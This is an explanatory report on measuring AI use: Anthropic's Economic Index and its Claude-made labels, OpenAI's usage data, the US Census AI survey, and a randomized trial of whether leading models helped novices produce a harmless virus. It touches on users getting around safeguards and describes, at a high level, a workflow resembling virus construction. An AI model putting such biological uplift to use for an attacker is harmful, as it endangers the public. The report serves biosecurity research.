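A task label gives little indication of how much help someone needed. "Debugging", for example, can mean correcting one line or reorganising a whole program. Anthropic therefore added five measures, which it calls "economic primitives".

| Measure | What Claude estimates | Average on Claude.ai, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | How long the task would take a person alone and with Claude, and whether the conversation contains several tasks | 3.1 hours alone, 15 minutes with Claude |
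| Skill | Years of education needed to understand the request and the reply, and whether the user could have managed without Claude | 12.2 years for the request |
| Purpose | Work, coursework or personal use | 46% work, 19% coursework, 35% personal |
| Autonomy | How far the user leaves decisions to Claude, from 1 to 5 | About 3.5 |
| Success | Whether Claude completed the task | 67% |

All five are Claude's own judgements. The fall from 3.1 hours to 15 minutes looks like a roughly twelvefold uplift, but nobody timed a person doing the work with or without AI, and no comparison group used a search engine. For the success rate, Claude would judge from the transcript whether it had solved the student's problem, but the real test is whether the next culture survives in the laboratory after the conversation ends.

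API customers had a lower success rate, 49%, and used Claude for work more often, in 74% of records. Their success rate fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. The trend line crossed 50% at a task length of 3.5 hours. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, had put the same threshold at two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a fixed set of software tasks. Anthropic warns against treating the two figures as equivalent, because its users choose what to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect to fail, the success rate will overstate what the model can do. A better model might not raise the rate, since people may give it harder work in response.

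The measures are most useful for correcting cruder ones. By November, 49% of occupations had at least a quarter of their tasks in the data. That figure is a crude measure of how deeply Claude is used, because it accumulates over successive editions and so cannot fall, and because a task needs only 15 conversations in a million to count. Anthropic's alternative weights each task by the worker's time and Claude's success rate. Microbiologists score lower on this measure than on the simple count because Claude appears in half of their tasks, but not in the hands-on research with specialised equipment that takes up most of their time.

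### What changed in the March and June editions

The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), again sampled a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, from February 5 to 12, 2026. It found that consumer use had broadened. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of Claude.ai conversations, down from 24%. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Requests became slightly simpler, needing 11.9 years of education to understand instead of 12.2, and the average US wage for the associated work fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

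Some of this is ordinary diffusion, as casual users arrive after the programmers. Some of it is because students in several countries were on holiday in early February, and some is because programmers moved to Claude Code, a tool that does programming work with less supervision and whose traffic appears in the API data. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, each with its own task label, so one programmer can produce many records in an afternoon. A rising share of API records therefore doesn't necessarily mean a matching rise in the number of people or the amount of finished work.

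Another measure shows how quickly a conclusion about diffusion can change. Anthropic divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A result of 1 means average use per person, and Denmark scored 2.1. To estimate how fast US states were becoming alike, the January edition fitted this equation:

ln(index now) = β × ln(index three months earlier)

If β is 1, the gaps between states never close. If β is 0.77, the simplest estimate in the January edition, a state with an index of 2 would drop to about 1.7 in three months, and most of the gap would disappear in little more than two years. But chance errors make this estimate of β too low. A state whose August figure was too low by chance will probably score higher in November even if nobody there changed their habits. A correction for this gave four to five years, so Anthropic published a range of two to five.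 With three more months of data, it revised the range to between five and nine years.

Even the slower range would be fast compared with the roughly 50 years that important technologies of the last century took to spread across the US. However, the equation measures how equally the states use Claude, and usage could become equal even if most people in every state rarely used it. Meanwhile, the gap between countries grew slightly.

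For the June edition, Anthropic replaced its one-week samples with a small sample of conversations every day, added a label for what each conversation produced, and linked the logs to a survey of about 9,700 users. Explanations were the most common product, at 17% of conversations in its chat and office tools, followed by documents and reports at 15%. The daily data also showed that personal use rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a bigger change than the one between November and February. This weekly pattern did not distort comparisons between the earlier editions, because both samples ran from one Thursday to the next, but one-week samples cannot separate a longer-term trend from seasonal variation.

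### How far to trust Claude's labels

Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for the new measures, meaning that a higher score should usually indicate more of the thing being measured. Its researchers compared Claude's labels with a human researcher's on a small set of Claude.ai conversations, which staff could read because users had sent feedback on them. For API traffic, they used internal and artificial examples. Neither set represents ordinary use. The researchers revised or discarded labels that performed badly. For task success, labels from a simple question matched human ratings better than labels from an elaborate one.

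Some outside data also support Claude's estimates. Its education estimates match workers' actual education levels fairly well across occupations, and its time estimates correlate with how long software engineers actually took. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that METR had since found a similar correlation when it compared Claude's estimates with completion times from an earlier study of developers.

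A correlation shows that Claude can tell long tasks from short ones, but not that its time estimates are accurate. If Claude doubled every estimate of the time a person would need alone, the correlation would stay the same, but every estimated speedup would double.

Such errors matter when larger claims are based on the labels. The January edition used the estimated time savings to calculate that current models and patterns of use imply an extra 1.8 percentage points of US productivity growth a year for a decade. Discounting for failed tasks cut this to 1.2 points using Claude.ai data and 1.0 using API data. The choice of which tasks to include had a greater effect. According to a footnote, the calculation leaves out tasks with fewer than 200 conversations, a cut-off Anthropic chose because it reproduced its earlier result. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised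 the estimate to about 5 points. The log data don't show which cut-off is right, so the forecast deserves much less confidence than the task counts it is based on.

Anthropic also changed the labelling model between the August and November samples, from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. Over the same months, the share of Claude.ai conversations in which people worked with Claude step by step rose five points to 52%, overtaking the share in which they mostly handed over the task. This reversed one of the previous edition's main findings. Anthropic suggests that new product features may explain the rise and says that changing the labelling model usually has modest effects. But a five-point rise is also modest, so the new model could explain some or all of it. Relabelling the August conversations with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much of the rise was real.

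### OpenAI's counts and the trouble with comparing them

In September 2025 OpenAI released a study of how consumers use ChatGPT, which the company's *How people are using ChatGPT* calls the largest to date. About 70% of requests had nothing to do with work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Nearly half asked for information or advice, and 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something or carry out a task.

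The study grew into a regular series called OpenAI Signals. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), a February 2026 release used 100,000 conversations with identifying details removed and showed the work share falling steadily from July 2024 to December 2025. The latest release, on October 26, extends the data to September 2026. It sorts work-related use in nearly 100 countries into 165 activities, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026). Anyone may download and reuse the data.

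Writing accounts for 21% of ChatGPT requests in the new data, down from 34% in July 2024, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Practical advice now has the largest share, at 28.1%, while help with coding accounts for only 4.6%. The number of writing requests could still have risen. If total requests doubled over the period, it would be almost a quarter higher.

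On Claude.ai, tasks from computing and mathematical occupations made up 35% of conversations in February. A reader who saw only one company's figure could conclude either that AI is largely a programmer's tool (from Claude's) or that programmers hardly use it (from ChatGPT's). The gap arises partly because the companies have different customers and use different categories, and partly because of what each leaves out. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programming and other long tasks, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably understates business and technical use. The omission matters more as Codex grows. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so coding could disappear from the ChatGPT figures even while programmers'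 use of OpenAI's models increased.

Three recent studies of scientists' AI use count it in different units, so their figures can't be added up to show how much scientists use AI. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) used 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, *AI for scientific discovery* (Anthropic, 2026) used 207,000 research sessions with Claude, and *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) used more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Common definitions would fix this fairly easily, and a regulator could ask companies to use them without seeing any conversations.

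The Open Source Economic Index, published in May 2026, tries to replicate this kind of work with public data, so that outsiders can read the conversations and check the labels. But public conversations that resemble ordinary use are hard to find. Outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and Anthropic found that some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use. Public data is therefore useful for testing a method but unreliable for estimating what share of AI use is work.

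### What logs do better than surveys

Company logs can produce published figures quickly. Results from the February sample appeared 40 days after it ended, and OpenAI published its September figures before the end of October. Unlike surveys, logs do not depend on people's memory or honesty. The samples are also so large that chance hardly affects the results. In a random sample of a million conversations, the measured share of a use whose true share is 1% will nearly always be between 0.98% and 1.02%.

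The daily data can also reveal sudden changes. Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and that they dropped sharply on April 16. Because the deadline was already known, it is a good test of whether the data can detect such changes. A new use of AI that spread as quickly would show up within days, if the labels included a category that fit it and someone checked the data.

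### What the index cannot show about harm

The categories come from labour economics and describe occupational tasks. They are not designed to separate growing a virus for a vaccine from growing one for an attack, which involves much of the same work. Anthropic also removed conversations that its systems had flagged as possible violations of its safety rules from its analysis of countries and states. It dropped Wyoming and the Seychelles altogether because a large fraction of the traffic from both was abusive. These exclusions are reasonable for economic research, but they remove data that would be especially useful for studying misuse.

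The grouping method is better suited to the job because it can reveal a use that nobody thought to list. When it finds violations, Anthropic's safety staff receive the results, and the company reports separately on malicious users it has caught. But Anthropic strongly advises against using the groups to measure how common a harm is. The instructions encourage Claude to name harmful behaviour plainly, so ordinary legal guidance may end up under "uncredentialed legal advice". If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no way to answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups.

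Classification errors distort estimates of rare harms the most. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves some kind of misuse, and that Claude catches all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of innocent conversations. The published share would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. A larger sample would reduce random error but would not correct this overestimate.

These logs do not record misuse of open-weight models such as Beam. People with something to hide have the best reason to switch to such models, so if misuse falls on Claude or ChatGPT, an index from one company cannot show whether attackers have given up or switched.

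These counts of customers also leave out the work a company does with its own unreleased models, which both sides of the debate over *AI 2027* want to know about. The companies sometimes publish separate figures on their staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, interactive AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Hours and volume of text do not show how much faster the research went, but a sharp rise in either would be worth investigating.

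The companies have no obligation to keep publishing these figures. Anthropic released editions of its index in January, March and June 2026, but in mid-November the index's web page still listed June 26 as the last update. OpenAI could also stop publishing its series or drop a category that had become embarrassing.

Access for outside researchers would reduce this dependence. In spring 2026 Anthropic let METR and teams at Stanford and Oxford design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations, and agreed that they could publish unwelcome findings. The researchers wrote the questions but saw only grouped answers. Anthropic first removed or edited groups covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations, mainly because they described how users had got around its safeguards. This caution is reasonable, because publishing such details could help other attackers. But it leaves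 the public version with the least detail on the behaviour a misuse researcher most needs to study, and only people with internal access can check what was left out.

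## The US Census survey and the dispute over the speed of diffusion

An AI company's logs cover only its own users. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey also covers businesses that use a rival's model or no AI at all, because the bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they use AI from any company. The survey has included this question since September 2023 and is the main source on how many American firms have adopted AI. People can use its results to argue that AI is spreading slowly or that it is spreading fast, partly because the bureau has changed the question twice.

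### Whom the bureau asks

The Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees every year and splits it into six groups, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one group of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business gets a link to the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year. The 24 questions cover topics such as hiring and demand, over the previous two weeks and the next six months. The survey leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and public administration, and responding is voluntary.

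The bureau publishes the results quickly. It had collected answers about the two weeks to October 4, 2026 by October 18 and published them on October 22. Its household surveys can take much longer. In one from June 2025, 57% of adults said that somebody in their household had used AI in the past two months. The bureau did not release this figure until April 2026, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026).

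Between November 17, 2025 and February 8, 2026, the bureau sent a supplement on AI to its whole sample. Only about 117,000 businesses, or one in ten, responded, as Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. That is enough to keep chance errors in the national figures small, but the businesses that answer may differ from those that don't. The bureau adjusts for state, industry and number of employees, but it cannot adjust for enthusiasm about technology. If firms that use AI were a quarter more likely to respond than similar firms that don't, a true AI use rate of 15% would appear as 18%.

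### What the 2026 supplement found

The published rate of 18% is the share of firms that used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. It counts every firm equally, regardless of size. When Bonney and colleagues weighted each firm by its number of employees, the rate rose to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it was 50% to 60%.

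Firms expected the unweighted rate to reach 22% within six months, which was nearly right. The rate was 21.8% in late July and passed 22% in August. Their forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share of businesses using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's account of a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

Most adopters (57%) used AI in three business functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Two thirds said that AI only helped people with their tasks and had not replaced or created any. Few firms reported any effect on employment, with 2.0% saying AI had reduced it and 2.3% saying AI had increased it, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*.

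Another result suggests that 18% is too low. In 23% of firms, workers used AI for tasks such as writing and document analysis, so at least 5% of firms had staff who used AI even though the firm said it did not. The owner of a small company may not think that "the business" uses AI when a receptionist asks ChatGPT to polish a letter.

### How the wording moved the headline

The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" because it wanted to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In November 2025 it began to ask whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions".

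| Period | What the question asked about | Firms that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Autumn 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | About 10% |
| Two weeks to November 16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to October 18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
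| Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

The first change added about seven percentage points, making the rate roughly 1.7 times as high. Hardly any of this can be real growth. The rate had risen by only 3.9 points in the year to September, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). At that pace, it would have risen by about half a point during the six weeks when a government shutdown interrupted the survey.

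The old wording had also misled people about large companies. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management made a chart from responses to the old question that seemed to show large companies cutting back on AI, with about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees answering yes. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that the figure under the new wording was around 30% by February 2026 and 41% by October.

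Firms might report still more use if the question were more detailed. The main European survey lists eight AI technologies and asks firms whether they use any of them for any purpose. In Europe, use for any purpose is on average five times as common as use in production. If the same ratio held in the US, about 34% of firms would have used AI for some purpose in early 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). That is twice the rate firms reported several months later in response to the reworded Census question. A list may remind managers of tools, such as meeting transcription software, that they would not think of when asked about AI in general.

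The second change came from President Trump, who ordered federal agencies on September 29, 2026, to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as Dickey describes in *AI by any other name?* The Census questionnaire has used the new term since October 19, with a note that it was formerly called AI. The rate dipped slightly and then reached 25.0%, the newest figure in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which the consultant Kent Applied compiled in late November.

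The share of businesses that do not know whether they use AI has risen to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026). It was 10% to 11% in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the new name caused the rise, but the rise affects the headline rate, which is calculated from all answers, including "do not know". If the 13.9% applies to the newest round, about 29% of the firms that did know answered yes.

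### Why one month can yield 20%, half and 62%

A hypothetical town has ten employers. A hospital with 910 staff uses AI to process bills, and nine shops with ten staff each don't use AI. Only 10% of the employers use AI, but 91% of workers have an employer that does. If 400 of the hospital's staff use AI in their own jobs, 40% of the town's workers use it at work. If another 200 workers use it only at home, 60% use it for something.

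The American figures differ for similar reasons. Allen notes that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of workers.

| Question | Who answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of firms used AI in the past two weeks? | Businesses of all sizes | 18% in winter 2025–26, 20.6% in mid-May 2026 |
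| What share of workers use generative AI for their jobs? | Individuals | 41% in November 2025, approaching 50% in 2026 |
| What share of people use generative AI at work or at home? | Individuals | 62% in May 2026 |
| What share of workers have an employer that uses AI? | Senior executives | 78% in November 2025 |

The 62% comes from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's regularly updated collection of surveys, *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* It probably describes adults aged 18 to 64, the group covered by the quarterly survey that seems to have produced it. Much of the difference between this figure and the one for workers comes from home use. In the second quarter of 2026, 54.8% of this age group used generative AI outside work, up from 45.9% a year earlier, according to the St. Louis Fed's data series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption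 Rate Outside of Work*.

Firm size cannot explain the whole gap between firms and workers. If employers know what their staff do, the share of workers who use AI at work cannot exceed the share whose employer uses it. Yet in late 2025 the survey of individuals found that 41% of workers used AI at work, while the Census supplement found that 32% had an employer that used it. The St. Louis Fed concludes that the gap came mostly from how use was measured. That is persuasive for the old question, but the new one still seems to miss a good deal of use. The executives' figure of 78% may be too high, because senior managers can feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

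Surveys of individuals differ even on whether AI use at work is growing. The Stanford monitor includes Gallup's polls and a survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, which show use rising towards 50%, and a survey by Hartley and colleagues, which shows it falling. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab warns that people may not report AI built into other software. As word processors and email programs add AI features, reported use could fall while actual use rises. But this underreporting should affect all three surveys, so differences in their samples and questions probably matter as well.

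### Wide use and shallow use

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to transform the economy over decades, read shallow use as a sign of slow diffusion. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, argues in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that AI has spread unusually fast.

The figures on breadth support the AI Futures Project. Generative AI reached 53% adoption within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to The Manila Times's (2026) summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index. The comparison with the computer is a little unfair, because households had to buy one, whereas anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. But many businesses now pay for AI, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share at more than half in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider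 whose customers may be keener on new software than the average firm.

The Census rate of AI use also grew fast while the survey's wording stayed the same, rising from 17.3% to 24.6% in less than 11 months. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. If this growth continues along the standard version of that curve, half of US firms will use AI by about the end of 2028, and the climb from 10% to 90% will take about nine years.

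Figures on the depth of AI use favour Narayanan and Kapoor. Only a quarter of the people who use generative AI, or about 15% of adults, use it daily. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

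However, use can be shallow today and still be deepening quickly. The share of US workers who used generative AI every day at work rose by 32% in the year to November 2025, to 12%. The share who used it at all grew about as fast. If AI had spread mainly to occasional users, daily use should have grown more slowly than overall use.

Both sides can accept most of these numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of electricity allows for a technology that spreads widely long before firms reorganise around it. The AI Futures Project bases its forecast mainly on something that hasn't happened yet. It expected AI to start improving itself in a repeating cycle within two to ten years and to become so capable that arguments based on the limits of earlier systems would no longer apply.

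### What measure of depth would decide

The finding that 57% of adopters use AI in three functions or fewer describes a single point in time, so it cannot show how fast firms' use of AI is changing. The previous supplement, from the winter of 2023–24, asked about types of AI technology instead of a broad set of business functions. If the bureau repeats the 2026 questions, it can measure a trend.

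Even a trend could mislead, because new adopters usually start small. Suppose every firm expands AI beyond three functions two years after it starts, and the number of adopters doubles every two years. Half of all adopters would then always be newcomers using AI in three functions or fewer. The survey would show the same shallow use year after year, even though every firm expanded its use after two years.

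A better measure would follow the same firms for several years and record how much of their work AI does. The Census survey cannot do this as designed, because the bureau replaces the sample every year and then does not survey those businesses again for at least another year. Counting the hours people spend with AI would also become less useful as agents improve, because a manager might spend ten minutes instructing an agent that then works all afternoon. The survey should therefore ask what share of finished work AI produced, how closely people supervised it, and whether the firm had redesigned jobs or processes around it.

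Bonney and colleagues found some evidence that the kind of use matters. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. After the researchers accounted for those two factors, workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts. These are correlations, but they suggest that economists learn less from counting chatbot users than from asking how a firm has reorganised.

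If AI did a quarter of the work at typical firms within three years of their adopting it, a forecast of gradual change over decades would look wrong. If nearly every firm used AI and it still did only a few percent of the work, Narayanan and Kapoor would have the stronger case about diffusion. Neither result would settle the argument about self-improving AI.

### Why the survey reveals so little about dangerous capabilities

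The Census question doesn't cover which model a business uses or how difficult the work is. A bakery that uses AI to write advertisements and a security company that uses it to break into networks both answer yes. If a new model could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous virus, firms that already used AI would still answer yes, so the reported rate of AI use would probably change less than it would after the release of a popular new bookkeeping tool.

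The survey is also too small to detect rare uses, even if the bureau asked about them and everyone answered honestly. Each two-week round gets about 20,000 responses, and the bureau withholds any estimate whose standard error is more than half the estimate. This means that roughly four or more respondents must report a use before the bureau can publish an estimate, so a use found in fewer than one firm in 5,000 would usually go unreported. Companies that build the most advanced models are far rarer than that, and confidentiality rules would stop the bureau from singling them out anyway.

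The survey could provide more information about defenders. In the two weeks to October 4, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, slightly above the national rate, according to Kent Applied. Nursing homes and other residential facilities were about half as likely to use it as outpatient providers such as doctors' offices. These figures don't show whether a clinic uses AI to write patient notes or to protect its network. The bureau has added a supplement on working from home, so it could add one on how firms find and fix security flaws. But small government agencies would still be missing, because the survey excludes public administration.

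## The wet-lab trial of 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the research non-profit Active Site tested whether AI would help a beginner make a virus. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave about half of them access to leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. All of them worked in a wet lab, where people handle real biological materials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

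The AI group did no better than the other group on the main measure. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate, so the result doesn't rule out that AI helps people make viruses.

### How Active Site ran the trial

Active Site advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Applicants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five participants were undergraduates. Half had backgrounds in biological subjects and another third in other sciences, engineering or mathematics, so they knew more science than most people, although they were beginners in the laboratory.

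Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The internet group could use search engines, online textbooks and YouTube, and could read forums but not post on them. Software blocked their access to chatbots and the AI summaries in search results. The AI group had the same resources plus the newest models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the results are closer to what AI could do for someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

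Three of the five tasks formed the "core" workflow. In these, participants had to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Together, they resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Active Site used low-risk materials throughout and designed the tasks so that the products of one were not used in the next.

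The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours. They received a goal for each task but no method, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked but could not ask anyone for help.

Before the participants started, Active Site registered its main outcome, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. This prevents researchers from presenting whichever result turns out most striking as the one they were looking for. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group had produced them, and anyone who dropped out was counted as failing the tasks they had not finished.

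The team lowered the pass mark for virus production after the sessions had ended, and it replaced the registered statistical test with one that suits small numbers better. It made both changes before it learned who was in which group, so it could not have chosen them to favour a particular result. This matters because the funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, and staff at several AI companies helped with the design and operations.

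### What the two groups achieved

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core workflow. The P value below is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

| Task | Internet group | AI group | Ratio | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
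| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

The AI group had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was significant. Cell culture came closest. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of the internet group, a significant difference (P = 0.025). This result deserves some caution because the team tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a lucky result, and the people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a purely random selection.

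The AI group also completed cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. To measure partial progress, Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, but these results are not independent, because a group in which more people start a task will tend to stay ahead at the later steps. A fairer analysis, which used only the furthest step each person reached, gave a probability of between 81% and 96% that AI helped people progress, depending on the task.

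Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. At the bottom of that range, AI makes success about a quarter less likely. The estimated probability of at least some benefit was about 86%. For the core workflow, the estimated ratio was 1.32, even though the AI group did slightly worse there, because the model also used the results from the other tasks. The team ran this analysis after they knew how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

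### Why the trial would probably have missed a doubling

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Before the trial, the team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core workflow. With about 75 people in each group, the trial would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large.

When planning the trial, the team assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at DNA assembly and 42% at virus production, but only 18% and 12% did. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 (17%) for a significant result, so even ten, twice as many as in the internet group, would not have been enough.

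Luck also affects how many people succeed in each group. Suppose the true success rate is 6.6% without AI and 13.2% with it. If Active Site ran the same trial many times, only about 29% of the trials would give a statistically significant result. For that chance to reach 80%, AI would have to raise the true rate to about 21%, more than three times the rate without it. The team's calculation is slightly more favourable, with a 36% chance of detecting a rise to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would take roughly 250 people in each group.

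Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the true success rate for beginners like these with mid-2025 AI was probably between 2% and 13%. If the true rate had been the 40% that the team planned for, a result as low as four would have been almost impossible. Even with these models, most science students could not complete the core workflow in eight weeks.

But the trial does not rule out an effect from AI. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. A gain of 7 points would mean 70 extra successes for every 1,000 people who tried.

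The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and participants didn't have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But an attacker could spend longer than eight weeks, practise with AI at home, and work with other people.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

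Although AI models already outperformed experts on many written biology tests in 2025, they had only a small effect in the trial. One explanation is that lab work relies on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain by doing a task or watching somebody else do it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, so the models could not look at their work. Those who used AI more did no better at cell culture. During the trial, the AI group became less confident that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them.

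Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. More people in the AI group than in the internet group produced the virus (14 compared with 9), but fewer completed the whole core workflow (4 compared with 5). DNA assembly held them back, and much of that task is choosing the right materials on a computer before lab work begins.

Researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the think tank RAND went through the AI group's conversations and notebooks to find out what went wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that 60 people in the AI group requested materials for DNA assembly. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones, which suggested that most then failed at the laboratory work. But many had requested several alternatives, and only 29 of the 60 used a workable plan in their final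 attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose a good plan may also have been more skilled in the lab. Still, the analysis weakens the claim that a lack of practical skill was the only obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to what newer models can do, although only another trial can show whether beginners would follow the better advice successfully.

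In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, other SecureBio scientists warn against relying on inexperience as a defence, arguing that the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026). More than half of the internet group learned cell culture without AI or a teacher, which gives this argument some support. But fewer than one in five managed DNA assembly, even in a good laboratory with everything provided, so inexperience was still a serious barrier to the complete workflow.

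### How far the forecasters missed

While the trial was under way, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute to collect forecasts of the results. The institute surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts for the core workflow with the results.

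| | Internet group | AI group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The median forecast for the AI group was about five times too high. This error is too large to attribute to the trial's size. If the true success rate had been 27%, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million. Even if the rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance would have been about one in 280.

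Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, although they know the work best. But their median forecasts imply a smaller gain from AI than those of the whole sample. Their larger mistake was to overestimate beginners, expecting 30% to succeed without AI. Perhaps people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it was to learn. The groups of forecasters were small, however, and Parry and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from the differences between them.

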